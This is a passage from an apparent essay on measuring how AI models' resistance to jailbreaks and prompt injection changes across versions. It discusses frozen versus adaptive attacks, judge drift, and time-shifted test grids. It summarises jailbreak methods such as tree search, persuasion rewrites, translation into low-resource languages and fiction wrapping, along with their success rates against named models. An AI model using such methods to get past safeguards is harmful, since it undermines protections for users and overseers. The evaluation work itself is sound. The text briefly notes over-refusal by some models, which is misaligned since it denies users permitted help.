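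With GPT-5 Mini, replaying the frozen attack would instead understate the effect of Spotlighting. The attack never worked on this model, even without Spotlighting, so a replay would show no benefit, while the search found a 28-point drop in attack success. Spotlighting changed attack success by only one point on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3. Nasr and colleagues ran the search once per case and say results vary a lot between runs, so I wouldn't read much into small differences here.

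Deciding what counts as an equal attacker takes some care, especially when the attackers are people. In the competition, Nasr and colleagues had participants attack the same task with and without a defence, and recorded the share of submissions that worked. That share was higher with the PromptGuard filter than without it on five of six models, rising from 9.3% to 23.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The filter can only block text, so it is unlikely to have helped attackers. More likely, different people put different amounts of effort into the two versions of the task, or people who found a working attack kept submitting shorter variants of it because shorter prompts scored more points.

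An attack's success depends on what the attacker knows about the defence as well as on effort. Against MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a different request, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when it had full details. A fair comparison should therefore give attackers the same number of queries, the same tools and the same kind of information about each version. This is hard when the old version has been public for a year and people have shared tips about it.

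Even then, a measured rate only shows what the attackers tested could do. Human attackers and an automated search both tried the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The automated search succeeded on 69% of them, while at least one human succeeded on every one. If an automated attacker happens to suit the old version better than the new one, the comparison will exaggerate the improvement even with equal budgets. Using several different types of attacker reduces this risk.

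### A more capable model facing the same attacker

An attacker can also fall behind without any change in safety training. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings, with 29 models as targets. They first removed the attacking models' safety training so that these models wouldn't refuse to take part. Each attacker used up to four jailbreak methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request.

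As a measure of general capability, the researchers used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Better-scoring models were more successful attackers and, with a few exceptions, harder targets. Success fell rapidly once the target's score passed the attacker's. For a typical target, the relationship was

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

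where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), a transformation that stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line.

For an attacker that scores 60% on the test, the formula predicts a success rate of about 31% against an old version that also scores 60%, and about 8% against a new version that scores 80%. This predicted fall comes entirely from the new version's higher score, because the two scores are the formula's only inputs, but the developer might credit it to a new safety measure. If the attacker upgrades to a model that also scores 80%, the predicted rate returns to 31%.

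The formula describes a pattern across existing models and doesn't prove that capability itself causes the resistance. More capable models are usually newer, and their developers may also have put more work into safety. But there is reason to expect some direct effect, since a more capable model should be better at following its safety guidelines and at working out what a user actually wants.

Safety training also matters. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that this is because the Llama 2 models refuse too much in general and Llama 3 8B seems to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models fit the usual pattern.

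An evaluation can reasonably hold the attacker equal in two ways. Using the same attacking model on both versions measures how much the change of version affects that attacker's success. Using the best attacking model available at each release shows whether the danger from up-to-date attackers has changed, but it mixes progress in attack with progress in defence.

Franco's results include both kinds of comparison. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacking model. Across two attack methods, it succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against Fable 5. For the more persistent method, most of the difference came from Fable 5 more often giving no reply. The rate was highest for Fable 5.1, at 8.19%, but by then Franco had switched to a newer attacking model because the first was no longer the strongest available. Panfilov and colleagues' findings suggest that a stronger attacker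 would raise the rate, so some of the apparent decline in robustness may come from the switch, as Franco also notes.

### The case for fixed sets, and for renewing them

One reason to use frozen attacks despite these problems is that they take fewer resources than adaptive ones. Zhan and colleagues needed about half an hour on a high-end graphics processor to generate each attack string, and Franco gave up on one adaptive method for Fable 5.1 because it was too expensive. Replaying a saved prompt takes a single query, so a developer can do it after every small update and quickly notice if an old weakness has returned.

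Fixed sets are also easier to repeat. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, point out that automated attackers write different prompts for each model, often with unequal computing budgets, and that small changes in the set-up can greatly alter the results. Giving every model the same prompts removes at least that source of variation. Fixed sets also remain the right test for attackers who only copy public prompts. Nasr and colleagues, who broke every filter they tried, still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

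The frozen set has to contain attacks that still work on some model. Franco made nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two models using fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, and succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. The success rate fell fourfold, but these attacks had almost stopped working before Fable 5 was released.

Jailbreak Distillation is a method for replacing such a set with little effort. It starts with 200 harmful requests and runs eight existing attack methods on four small open models to produce a large pool of prompts. It then keeps the roughly 500 that work best across those four models, on the theory that a prompt that works on several models will probably work on others. The selected single-message prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on models not used in the selection, compared with 53.1% for prompts picked at random from the same pool and 18.4%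 for the plain requests.

The main advantage for comparing versions is that the attacks were built for models other than the two being compared, which removes the selection bias against the old version. Zhang and colleagues also checked for bias towards related models. When they left out all the Llama models or all the Gemma models while building the set, success rates on other members of the same family changed by less than two points.

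When *Jailbreak Distillation* rebuilt its benchmark without any of the original prompts, the ranking of ten models stayed nearly the same, with only 4 of the 45 pairs changing order. A developer who trains on one edition can therefore be tested on a new one soon afterwards. The benchmark still tests transfer attacks, though, and the paper says that it does not replace attempts to break a specific model.

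Renewing an attack set can also add new types of attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that automatically turns published papers into working attacks and runs them all on the same ten models. The strongest attacks exceeded 90% success on up to eight of the ten. Older or smaller collections can miss weaknesses that only a newer type of attack reveals.

The drawback of renewing the test is that its difficulty changes. If the old version scored 40% on last year's edition and the new version scores 40% on this year's, the new version may be much more robust, or this year's prompts may be weaker. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, in which the basket of goods changes as people's shopping does. They suggest keeping one stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and a second set that changes constantly. Statisticians can link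 an old basket to a new one by pricing both in the same month. Evaluators can similarly link two editions of a test by running both model versions on both editions, but only if the developer keeps the old version available.

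## Testing each version against attacks from each date

Running two model versions on two editions of a test gives a table with a row for each version and a column for each edition. Biologists use larger tables of this kind to study parasites and hosts, which also keep changing in response to each other.

### Hosts and parasites from different times

In a time-shift experiment, researchers expose hosts from one point in time to parasites from the hosts' past, present and future. Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella (2015), in *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*, explain that this requires organisms that researchers can revive, for example from buried seeds, dormant eggs or frozen samples. Hosts or parasites that have been adapting should do well against opponents from their past.

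In *CRISPR-Cas immunity leads to a coevolutionary arms race*, Common, Morley and colleagues (2019) tested bacteria from different dates against viruses from different dates, using a bacterium and a virus that kills it. The bacterium's immune system, CRISPR, copies short pieces of the virus's DNA into the bacterium's genome and uses them to recognize and cut up the same virus later. The virus can escape if the matching stretch of its DNA mutates. This is a lot like a developer training a model on the attacks in circulation while attackers reword them.

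The researchers grew bacteria and viruses together for up to 30 days. From each of eight populations they took 12 bacterial and 12 viral samples on days 1, 4 and 9, then tested every virus against every bacterium from the same population, about 10,000 pairings in all. The table shows the average share of bacteria that the viruses infected:

| | Day 1 viruses | Day 4 viruses | Day 9 viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
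| Day 1 bacteria | 98% | 90% | 85% |
| Day 4 bacteria | 17% | 74% | 79% |
| Day 9 bacteria | 0% | 1% | 36% |

The day 1 viruses in the left column correspond to a frozen attack set. They infected nearly all the bacteria from day 1 and none from day 9, a fall of 98 points. But the viruses had changed too, and those from day 9 still infected 36% of the bacteria from their own day. Someone who tested only the day 1 viruses would wrongly conclude that the bacteria had become immune. Infection between viruses and bacteria of the same day fell by 62 points, and the other 36 points are due to the staleness of the day 1 viruses. The gap was wider on day 4, when infection by the day 1 viruses had fallen by 81 points and same-day infection by only 24.

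The 36% figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 56%. It also comes from populations that Common and colleagues selected because the virus had lasted at least nine days. In most of the other populations, the virus died out sooner or soon afterwards, so the viruses in the selected populations were relatively successful.

In the top row, viruses from day 9 did no better on day 1 bacteria than the original viruses had, and possibly a little worse. The original viruses already infected almost all of these bacteria, so there was little room for improvement to show. Someone who tested a new attack method only on an old, weak model could miss an improvement for the same reason.

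Same-day infection fell in this experiment, but it can also stay flat while both sides adapt. Koskella and Parr (2015), in *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*, collected leaves from eight trees in an English park every month from June to September, froze them, and later extracted the bacteria and viruses living inside. In July, 90% of the bacteria resisted viruses from their own tree and month, and in September 89% did.

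In the cross-tests, however, September bacteria resisted July viruses better than July bacteria had. They also resisted viruses from earlier months about 11 points better than viruses from their own month. The bacteria had become harder to infect with any given virus, and the viruses had changed enough to make up for it. Likewise, if attackers adapt to each release and their success rate stays at 10% for three releases, the developer may still have made progress on every one.

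Koskella and Parr also showed that July bacteria were highly susceptible to the samples from earlier months, which ruled out the possibility that those samples simply contained few viruses. AI evaluators can do a similar check by rerunning the old attacks on the old version at the same time as on the new one. If the attacks no longer work on the old version either, something other than the change of version is responsible, such as the judge or a setting. Koskella and Parr couldn't rule out a change in the mix of species over the summer. They were studying whole communities, so September may have had different bacteria and viruses rather than better adapted ones.

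Testing attacks from several past dates can also show whether resistance lasts. In an arms race, hosts stay resistant to older parasites, while under fluctuating selection they resist recent parasites but lose their resistance to older ones. The September bacteria fitted the arms-race pattern, since they resisted viruses from all three earlier months. Earlier work by Koskella on viruses from the same trees found something closer to fluctuation, with the viruses doing best against bacteria from the recent past and less well against those from several months before. AI developers who train each release on the latest attacks could likewise find that an attack from three versions ago works again, which a comparison of two adjacent versions wouldn't catch.

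### The same problem in simulated evolution

Computer scientists ran into this difficulty when they began to evolve programs by having them compete. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, who simulated the evolution of pursuers and evaders, described it in "Tracking the Red Queen" (1995). If pursuers catch half the evaders in generation 100 and half in generation 500, both populations may have improved enormously or not at all.

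Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call a graph of scores against current opponents over time "effectively meaningless", because the opponents change from one generation to the next. To address this, Cliff and Miller saved the best individual from each generation and, after the simulation, tested it against the best opponent from every earlier generation. They displayed the results as a grid of shaded squares. Steady progress should appear as a smooth gradation, because later individuals beat older opponents by growing margins. If the populations keep returning to earlier strategies, the grid should show diagonal bands.

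Cartlidge and Bullock tested this on rock-paper-scissors, where progress is limited because any favourite move can be beaten. Two populations of 20 players evolved for 256 generations. When one population came to favour rock, the other moved towards paper, so the first then moved towards scissors. A full cycle took about 40 generations. Selection always favoured the players who did best against their current opponents, but there was no lasting improvement, and the grid had the expected bands.

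Real grids are usually messier. Of the 22 grids that Cartlidge and Bullock found in published work, eight showed steady progress, four showed none, and ten were an irregular patchwork resembling tartan. None had regular bands. Their experiments showed that irregular cycles and random drift can both produce tartan, and you can't tell which did from the grid alone. The same is true of a grid of AI versions, so if success rates go up and down with no clear pattern, evaluators also need to look at which kinds of attack work on which version.

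A grid also tests only the opponents included in it. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish progress against current, ancient, and new opponents. They report that experiments with competing populations had not shown long-term progress that extends to new opponents. Instead, the populations usually dropped and rediscovered similar strategies repeatedly. So a model that resists every attack in its developer's archive may still be vulnerable to an attacker with a different approach. Evaluators can check for this by keeping one attacker out of the developer's training loop and using it only for testing.

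### Reading a grid with two versions

For two AI versions, the smallest useful grid has four cells. Three of the rates below are true rates from the worked example earlier. The fourth, 25%, is new and also invented:

| | Attacks built for the old version | Attacks built for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 40% | 25% |
| New version | 16% | 30% |

In the left column, attack success falls by 24 points from the old version to the new one, which is the effect on frozen attacks. In the right column, it rises by 5 points, so an evaluator with only the newer attacks would conclude that the new version was slightly worse. The changes differ because each set of attacks works best on the version it was built for.

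Across each row, the version stays fixed and the attacks change. In the bottom row, which shows the new version, success rises by 14 points because the older attacks are stale. In the top row, which shows the old version, success falls by 15 points, so attackers who have moved on to the new version will have less success against people who still use the old one.

The diagonal from 40% to 30% gives the version effect of 10 points, if attackers put the same effort into both versions. The other diagonal, from 25% to 16%, is a rough comparison for attackers who have to develop their attacks on something other than their target.

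*Host-pathogen coevolution and the emergence of broadly neutralizing antibodies in chronic infections* (Nourmohammad, Otwinowski and Plotkin, 2015) uses time-shifted tests to split the change in each population's average fitness, for viruses and for antibodies, into a part from its own adaptation and a part from the other population's. The data come from two patients with HIV, whose viruses other researchers had tested against antibodies from earlier and later in the infection. In the invented grid, the equivalent is that the new version lowers attack success by 24 points and the attackers then raise it by 14.

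There is another way to split the diagonal, which treats the two sets of attacks alike. Call the cells in the top row a and b, and those in the bottom row c and d. Then

a − d = ½[(a − c) + (b − d)] + ½[(a − b) + (c − d)]

The first half compares the versions on the same attacks by averaging the falls down the two columns, and here it comes to 9.5 points. The second half compares the attacks on the same versions by averaging the differences across the rows, and it comes to 0.5 points. This is close to zero because the two sets of attacks are about equally strong overall. If the attackers had switched to a better method before they turned to the new version, the second half would be clearly negative, and the diagonal would understate how much the version had improved.

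This last case is common, because attack methods also improve between releases. An evaluator can address it by using an attacker for each column instead of a fixed list of prompts, and having that attacker develop new attacks for every version. Each column then compares the versions fairly, and each row shows how much the attackers have improved.

This comparison can't show which version is harder to attack if every success rate is 100%. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) presents an automated attacker that breeds and recombines prompts, and reports that it succeeded on every request tried, against all 36 target models. That result partly reflects the protocol, because the search ends when the judge guiding it accepts an answer, and the same judge determines the reported result. The number of queries the search needs is more useful for comparisons, and the paper gives a median of 24 per request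 across five of the models. The program can also score an attack on how well it carries over to other settings, but the experiments didn't use this feature, so the paper doesn't measure how often an attack found on one version works on the next.

### Three Anthropic models and two attackers

Franco's study of three Anthropic models, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, contains part of such a grid. In the first round, the attacker was a version of the open model Qwen3-32B without its safety training, and the targets were Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Some months later Franco tested Fable 5.1 using a newer attacker, based on Qwen3.8-27B. All three targets faced the same requests and the same two attack methods:

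| | Older attacker | Newer attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | Not tested |
| Fable 5 | 2.72% | Not tested |
| Fable 5.1 | Not tested | 8.19% |

The fall from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 runs down a column, so both versions faced the same attacker. The rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 runs diagonally, so both the version and the attacker changed. Testing Fable 5 against the newer attacker would separate the two effects. If the attack success rate in that test were 3%, nearly all of the 5.5-point rise would come from the change of version. If it were 8%, almost none would. If it were 12%, Fable 5.1 would be more robust than Fable 5.

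The two attack methods behaved very differently. In tree search, the attacking model tries several prompts, scores the replies and develops the most promising ones further. In the persuasion method, it rewrites the request once, using a technique such as an appeal to authority, without seeing how the target responds. Franco also reports success rates that leave out attempts where the target returned an empty reply:

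| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Franco gives three reasons to doubt that the change of attacker explains the whole rise.

One argument is that a stronger attacker should help about equally with every method, but the gap between the two Fable models is 16-fold on persuasion and "exactly zero" on tree search once empty replies are left out. The study's tables don't support either number. The gap on persuasion is about 18-fold over all attempts and 14-fold among answered ones. On tree search, the attack success rate among answered attempts rose by about a quarter, from 9.74% to 12.07%. The wrong figures may be left over from an earlier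 version of the study, which used a different panel of judges.

The corrected numbers still show a much larger change on persuasion than on tree search. But a better attacker wouldn't necessarily help equally with both. Persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes a single prompt, while tree search gives a weaker attacker feedback and more tries, which can make up for some of its weakness.

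The scorer that steers tree search also changed between rounds. Qwen3.7 Max, a separate model, scored the replies in the first round, while the attacking model did its own scoring in the second. The judges later confirmed 94% of the successes that the new scorer flagged on Fable 5.1, compared with 60% of those that the old scorer flagged on Fable 5, which suggests that the new scorer was stricter. A stricter scorer may lower the measured success rate by overlooking real successes, which then never reach the judges. It may also raise the rate by continuing the search where a laxer scorer would have stopped at a false success. The new attacker's effect could therefore be larger than the small change on tree search suggests.

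Franco also argues that a stronger attacker shouldn't make a target safer, yet tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. (The study correctly describes this as "nearly halved" in one place, but as more than halved in two others.) The drop does suggest that more changed than the attacker's overall strength, but tree search is the method whose scorer had changed. Successful persuasion attempts in this category rose from 1 to 34, and the rate for both methods combined hardly moved, from 5.15% to 5.02%. Even a real improvement on child safety wouldn't show what caused the rise in other categories.

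The remaining argument, that the two attackers are similar in size and come from the same model family, is weak because a newer model can be much more capable than an older one of the same size. Franco also made the swap to use a stronger attacker.

Panfilov and colleagues' formula, which relates attack success to the capabilities of the attacker and the target, gives a rough estimate of how much a more capable attacker could raise attack success. If the older attacker scores 65% on the capability test they used and the two Fable models are equally capable, a newer attacker scoring 72% would explain the whole rise on tree search, but it would have to score 91% to explain the rise on persuasion. The formula was not designed for these exact methods, so these figures are only rough. They suggest that the new attacker could account for all of the rise on tree search, while most of the rise on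 persuasion probably comes from Fable 5.1 itself.

Franco takes a similar but broader view, that the direction of the change is defensible but its exact size is not. Franco says that rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the matter. For persuasion, a small rerun could be enough. On 1,000 of the requests, the older attacker's success rate implies about 4 successes against Fable 5, while the newer attacker would have about 76 if it did as well against Fable 5 as it did against Fable 5.1. For tree search, the rerun would need the new scorer as well as the newer attacker.

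The same panel of five judge models scored all three targets' answers. This rules out judge drift, though the panel could still make different mistakes on different targets' answers.

### What empty replies do to the comparison

Leaving out empty replies also changes the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which faced the same attacker. Tree search succeeded 3.5 percentage points less often on Fable 5 over all attempts, but only 0.4 points less often among answered attempts. Persuasion succeeded less often on Fable 5 even among answered attempts. Across both methods, Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of attempts, Fable 5 to 56% and Fable 5.1 to 76%.

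The answered-only rate shouldn't be treated as the true one, because it can hide a fall in harmful answers. For example, suppose an old version answers all 100 attack prompts and gives harmful answers to 10. A new version returns nothing for 50 of the prompts, including 5 of those 10, and still gives harmful answers to the other 5. Attack success falls from 10% to 5% across all prompts, but among answered prompts it stays at 10% (5 of 50). The answered-only rate therefore makes the new version look no better, even though it gave half as many harmful answers.

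The answered-only rate helps show how well the empty replies were targeted. If it stays the same, the new version blocked dangerous and harmless exchanges in equal proportion, as it would by blocking at random. If it falls, either the version also did better on the prompts it answered, or the blocking caught mostly dangerous exchanges. Fable 5's blocking under tree search looks much like random blocking. That still protects against attackers, but it might be very annoying for ordinary users, whose requests the test did not include.

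If a safety filter produces empty replies, they are part of the defence, and excluding them removes the effect the evaluator wants to measure. But counting empty replies caused by a technical fault as failed attacks makes the defence look stronger than it is. Evaluators should report the attack success rate both with and without empty replies, and give the reason for the empty replies where they can find it out.

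A subtler problem with comparing answered-only rates is that each rate covers only the prompts that one model answered, so the models no longer face the same test. For persuasion, an evaluator could fix this by sending identical prompts to both versions and counting only those that both answered. That isn't possible for tree search, because its prompts depend on the target's replies.

### Linking old attacks to new ones

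The missing Fable 5 cell is a missing overlap. Statisticians create overlaps deliberately when they replace a measuring instrument, by taking measurements with the old and new instruments at the same time. Suppose a price index follows an outdated basket of goods. In December the old basket costs $120 and its replacement costs $80. A year later the new basket costs $84. Because the statisticians priced both baskets in December, they can see that the new one rose by 5%, and they raise the index by 5% from its December level. Comparing the old basket's $120 with the new basket's $84 would mistake the change of basket for a fall in prices.

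Exam boards face the same problem when they write a new paper every year. If this year's marks are higher, the candidates may be better or the questions may be easier. One solution is to repeat some of last year's questions. If this year's candidates do no better on those, the rest of the paper was probably easier, and the board can adjust the marks, a process called equating.

Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest running new rounds of security benchmarks every few months, as some software-testing competitions do. To compare scores across rounds, the rounds need to share either attack prompts or a model version. Repeating prompts is a poor choice because developers may train on them. Retesting an old model version is better, as long as its developer leaves it unchanged, because it then can't have been trained on the attacks from earlier rounds.

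Here is how this could work, with invented numbers:

| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 40% | Not tested |
| Version 2 | 20% | 50% |
| Version 3 | Not tested | 25% |

Attacks succeeded 40% of the time against version 1 on the first edition of the test and 25% of the time against version 3 on the second. Comparing these rates understates the improvement because the second edition is harder. Against version 2, attacks succeeded 20% of the time on the first edition and 50% on the second. Version 3 had half version 2's rate on the second edition, so its expected rate on the first is about 10%.

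The estimate depends on the scale. Linking odds rather than rates gives 7.7%. Subtracting percentage points gives 40 − 20 − 25 = −5%, which is impossible. All these calculations also assume that the change from version 2 to version 3 would have been about the same size on either edition. That assumption fails if the developer trained version 3 mainly on the type of attack that fills the second edition.

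Errors can also accumulate across links. In the earlier example, two versions were equally vulnerable, but only 40 of the 100 prompts that worked on one also worked on the other. With that overlap, an evaluator who builds a new edition against each release and replays it on the next will measure attack success falling to 40% of its previous level at every link. After three links, the index would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4% of its starting value. That looks like a 94% improvement, although no version was harder to attack than the one before. Evaluators can avoid this bias by building every edition on models outside the series.

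Overlapping tests are simpler when attackers adapt. At each release, the evaluator runs the current attacker from scratch against both the new version and the previous one. For ten versions and ten attackers, this takes 19 tests instead of the 100 in a full grid. It compares each new version fairly with the previous one and shows how much the attacker has improved since the last release. It mainly requires keeping the previous version available, with the same filters and settings it had when it was current.

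## Scoring the same answers again when the judge has changed

Even if attackers put equal effort into both versions, the two success rates may not be comparable, because the evaluator may have used different judges to score the answers. An evaluator who kept the answers can measure this judge drift with fairly little work, since nobody has to attack either model again.

### How a judge changes

An evaluator may replace the judge model with a newer one, but the judge can also change without any decision by the evaluator. Many evaluators use a judge through its provider's servers, and the name they request may refer to a different model a month later. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 language models as essay markers and had each one score the same 12 essays at three points during the study to catch any silent change. One model failed a later check completely because its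 provider had cut off access to it. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that even requesting a fixed version by name can't rule out a silent change unless the provider also returns a fingerprint, a code that identifies the exact system behind the answer.

The judge model can also stay the same while the scoring prompt, the threshold or the definition of success changes. One judge in the comparison of jailbreaks by Nguyen and colleagues decides whether an answer is a refusal, then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

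(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the attack succeeds if the score is above 0.5. An answer rated 3 on both scales gets exactly 0.5, so it counts as a failure. If someone later changed the rule to "at least 0.5", every such answer would become a success.

Human judges can also change their standards over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that people voting on pairs of models had become harder to please. The pairs included 18 models that had not changed. For 17 of them, voters increasingly said that both answers were bad, and the average rise was 1.4 percentage points a month. After the researchers subtracted the trend in other unchanged pairs, only 0.19 points a month remained.

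*PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" more broadly, to include a fixed judge that stops agreeing with people because the cases have changed. That is a different problem from a change in the judge, and it needs a different test.

### Both judges on the same answers

Let j₁ be the old judge and j₂ the new one, and let a and a′ be the attacks used on the old and new versions. The reported fall splits into two parts:

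R(old, a, j₁) − R(new, a′, j₂) = [R(old, a, j₁) − R(old, a, j₂)] + [R(old, a, j₂) − R(new, a′, j₂)]

The first bracket is the drift on the old version's answers, and the second is the fall when one judge scores everything. The only new rate is R(old, a, j₂), which the evaluator gets by having the new judge score the stored old answers. This works even if the old judge no longer exists, as long as its verdicts were saved. But rescoring can't replace a rerun if the old judge also guided the search for attacks.

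In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) collected several models' answers to harmful requests, with and without a defence. The defence makes the model check its first answer and replace it if the check finds harm. They scored the answers with GPT-5 nano, and later scored them all again with GPT-5 mini. The table below shows some of their results, with the size of each fall in brackets. The last column combines the old judge's score without the defence and the new judge's score with it, as an evaluator who changed judges between two tests would do.

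| Target and disguise of the request | Old judge for both | New judge for both | Old judge, then new judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, code | 83% → 10% (73) | 68% → 5% (63) | 83% → 5% (78) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, formal logic | 55% → 26% (29) | 42% → 17% (25) | 55% → 17% (38) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, formal logic | 56% → 41% (15) | 52% → 28% (24) | 56% → 28% (28) |

These falls overstate what the defence would achieve in practice, because in the test it had access to the undisguised request. That doesn't affect the comparison of judges, since both scored the same answers. In the second row, changing judges partway makes the fall look like 38 points, but using either judge throughout gives a fall of at most 29.

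In the Claude row, the new judge lowered the rate by 4 points without the defence and by 13 points with it. Drift therefore accounts for either 4 or 13 of the 28 points, depending on which answers the evaluator uses to measure it. The split between a mitigation and other changes depends on order in the same way. When the old judge is still available, the simplest solution is to publish all four rates.

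Across 60 test conditions, attack success was 6.8 points lower on average under the new judge, with changes ranging from a 22-point drop to a 1-point rise. The drop averaged 12.3 points for undefended models but was 2 points or less for one defence under which attacks rarely worked. When few attacks are counted as successes, a stricter judge can reclassify only those few as failures. Scoring both conditions in a comparison with the stricter judge therefore tends to shrink the point difference in attack success between them, as it did in most of the comparisons here.

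The two judges' scores seem to have differed mainly on half-finished programs. When a model wrote the framework of a harmful program but left out the harmful part, some judges counted it as a success and others didn't. The researchers also compared GPT-5 nano with three judges from other developers on the code attack. The success rates differed by a factor of two to four between judges, but all four judges gave lower rates with the defence active.

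A judge may also give different verdicts when it scores the same answers twice. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same 100 answers in a repeat run, but the same judge changed 7 of its verdicts for one attack and 3 for another. Most of the changes cancelled out, so the success rate moved by only one point for each attack. An evaluator who wants to attribute individual changed verdicts to a new judge should first run the old judge twice on the same answers to see how often its verdicts change.

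Changing the judge can make very little difference when success is easy to check. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) had three other judges re-score 3,384 responses to questions with short factual answers, and the accuracy rate moved by at most 0.8 percentage points. The same may hold for tests that count an AI agent's actions, but judges have much more room to disagree about harmful text. Gao's *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges on 596 answers that people had labelled. A specialised classifier caught 97% of the successful attacks, while three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%.

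### A keyword rule and a model judge

The largest gap comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models with 50 harmful requests each. One method translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the answer back into English. The researchers scored it in three ways:

| Scoring method | Successes out of 150 | Rate |
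|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule: no stock phrase of refusal | 144 | 96.0% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 94 | 62.7% |
| Model judge: specific and convincing help | 4 | 2.7% |

A developer who switched from the keyword rule to the model judge between two releases could report that translation attacks had almost stopped working, even if the model hadn't changed.

Many of the answers were useless to an attacker. The researchers read the 50 answers that a separate scorer had selected for one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which can satisfy the keyword rule.

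The 93-point gap can't be attributed entirely to the difference between judges, because they may not have scored the same answers. The method produced four answers per request, one for each language. According to the paper, the keyword rule counted a success if any of the four lacked a refusal phrase, the model judge scored all four and the highest score counted, and the classifier received only one answer, which the separate scorer had chosen. But Nguyen and colleagues say that the thesis behind the paper doesn't fully specify which answers each judge received. If the paper's account is right, the keyword rule and the model judge were both applied to all four answers, so the selection of answers can't explain much of the gap between them. It could explain more of the gap between either of them and the classifier.

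The model judge did not always give the lowest rate. For a method that wraps the request in layers of fiction, the classifier found no successes in 150 cases, while the model judge found 56. Switching from the classifier to the model judge would make translation attacks look much weaker and fictional ones much stronger. The effect on a benchmark's overall success rate would depend on how many attacks of each type the benchmark contained.

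### New judges in tests of answer quality

Most research on replacing judges is about the quality of answers or other texts, not about harm. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, gave the same answers from four datasets to two series of judges: four sizes of the model Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. People had already labelled the answers, so the researchers could measure each judge's accuracy. They compared neighbouring judges on the examples where both gave a readable verdict, and corrected for running 18 such tests.

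Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size made a clear difference, and only on two datasets. On one of them, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points on the datasets where judges choose between two answers.

Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar attack success rates, so it doesn't show that an evaluator can safely move from one MiniMax release to the next. Suppose one judge's only errors are wrongly marking 10 of 100 answers as successful attacks, while another's only errors are missing 10 real successes. Both are 90% accurate, but their attack success rates differ by 20 points. The evaluator also needs to know how many verdicts changed in each direction.

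Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They had three pairs of open models score 348 machine-learning research proposals whose flaws human reviewers had identified. They fixed every file of each model so that no silent update could affect the scores, and they registered their main tests in advance.

The new Qwen judge was more lenient than its predecessor by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 looked stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of selected proposals, but the average difference on the wider pool was too small to distinguish from zero, because Gemma 4 was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific explanation for each. In a further test, GPT-5.5 was clearly stricter than GPT-5.4. Sunkavalli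 also found no consistent direction in essay marking, where all five changes of judge version shifted the scores, three towards strictness and two towards leniency, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

- The whole scale moves but the order of the items stays the same. The evaluator can adjust the scores.
- The order of the items changes. No adjustment to the old scores can restore it, so the evaluator has to score the items again or keep the old judge.
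- The judge stops telling good items from bad ones. The evaluator should not use it.

They propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on items of known quality to find out which of the three has happened. Their thresholds for telling the three apart are provisional because they chose them after seeing much of the data. The audit gave the right diagnosis for the GPT pair, which they then confirmed on the full pool.

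Attack tests would need a modified audit. A judge that marks 93% of a robust model's answers as failed attacks may be working perfectly, so the audit has to include answers that people have confirmed as successes. The change of order also matters, because a new version's answers are often of a different kind from the old version's, with more partial help or more refusals, and a judge like Gemma 4 could become stricter on one kind and more lenient on the other.

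### Did the system change or the judge?

Stored answers from two releases make a direct comparison possible. A company that monitors a live product has a harder problem: scores suddenly drop, and it must decide whether the product got worse or the judge changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, presents a test for this, again using answer quality. It works as follows:

1. Before monitoring begins, people score a fixed set of answers, called anchors. The judge scores them too, and the average gap between its scores and the human ones becomes the baseline.
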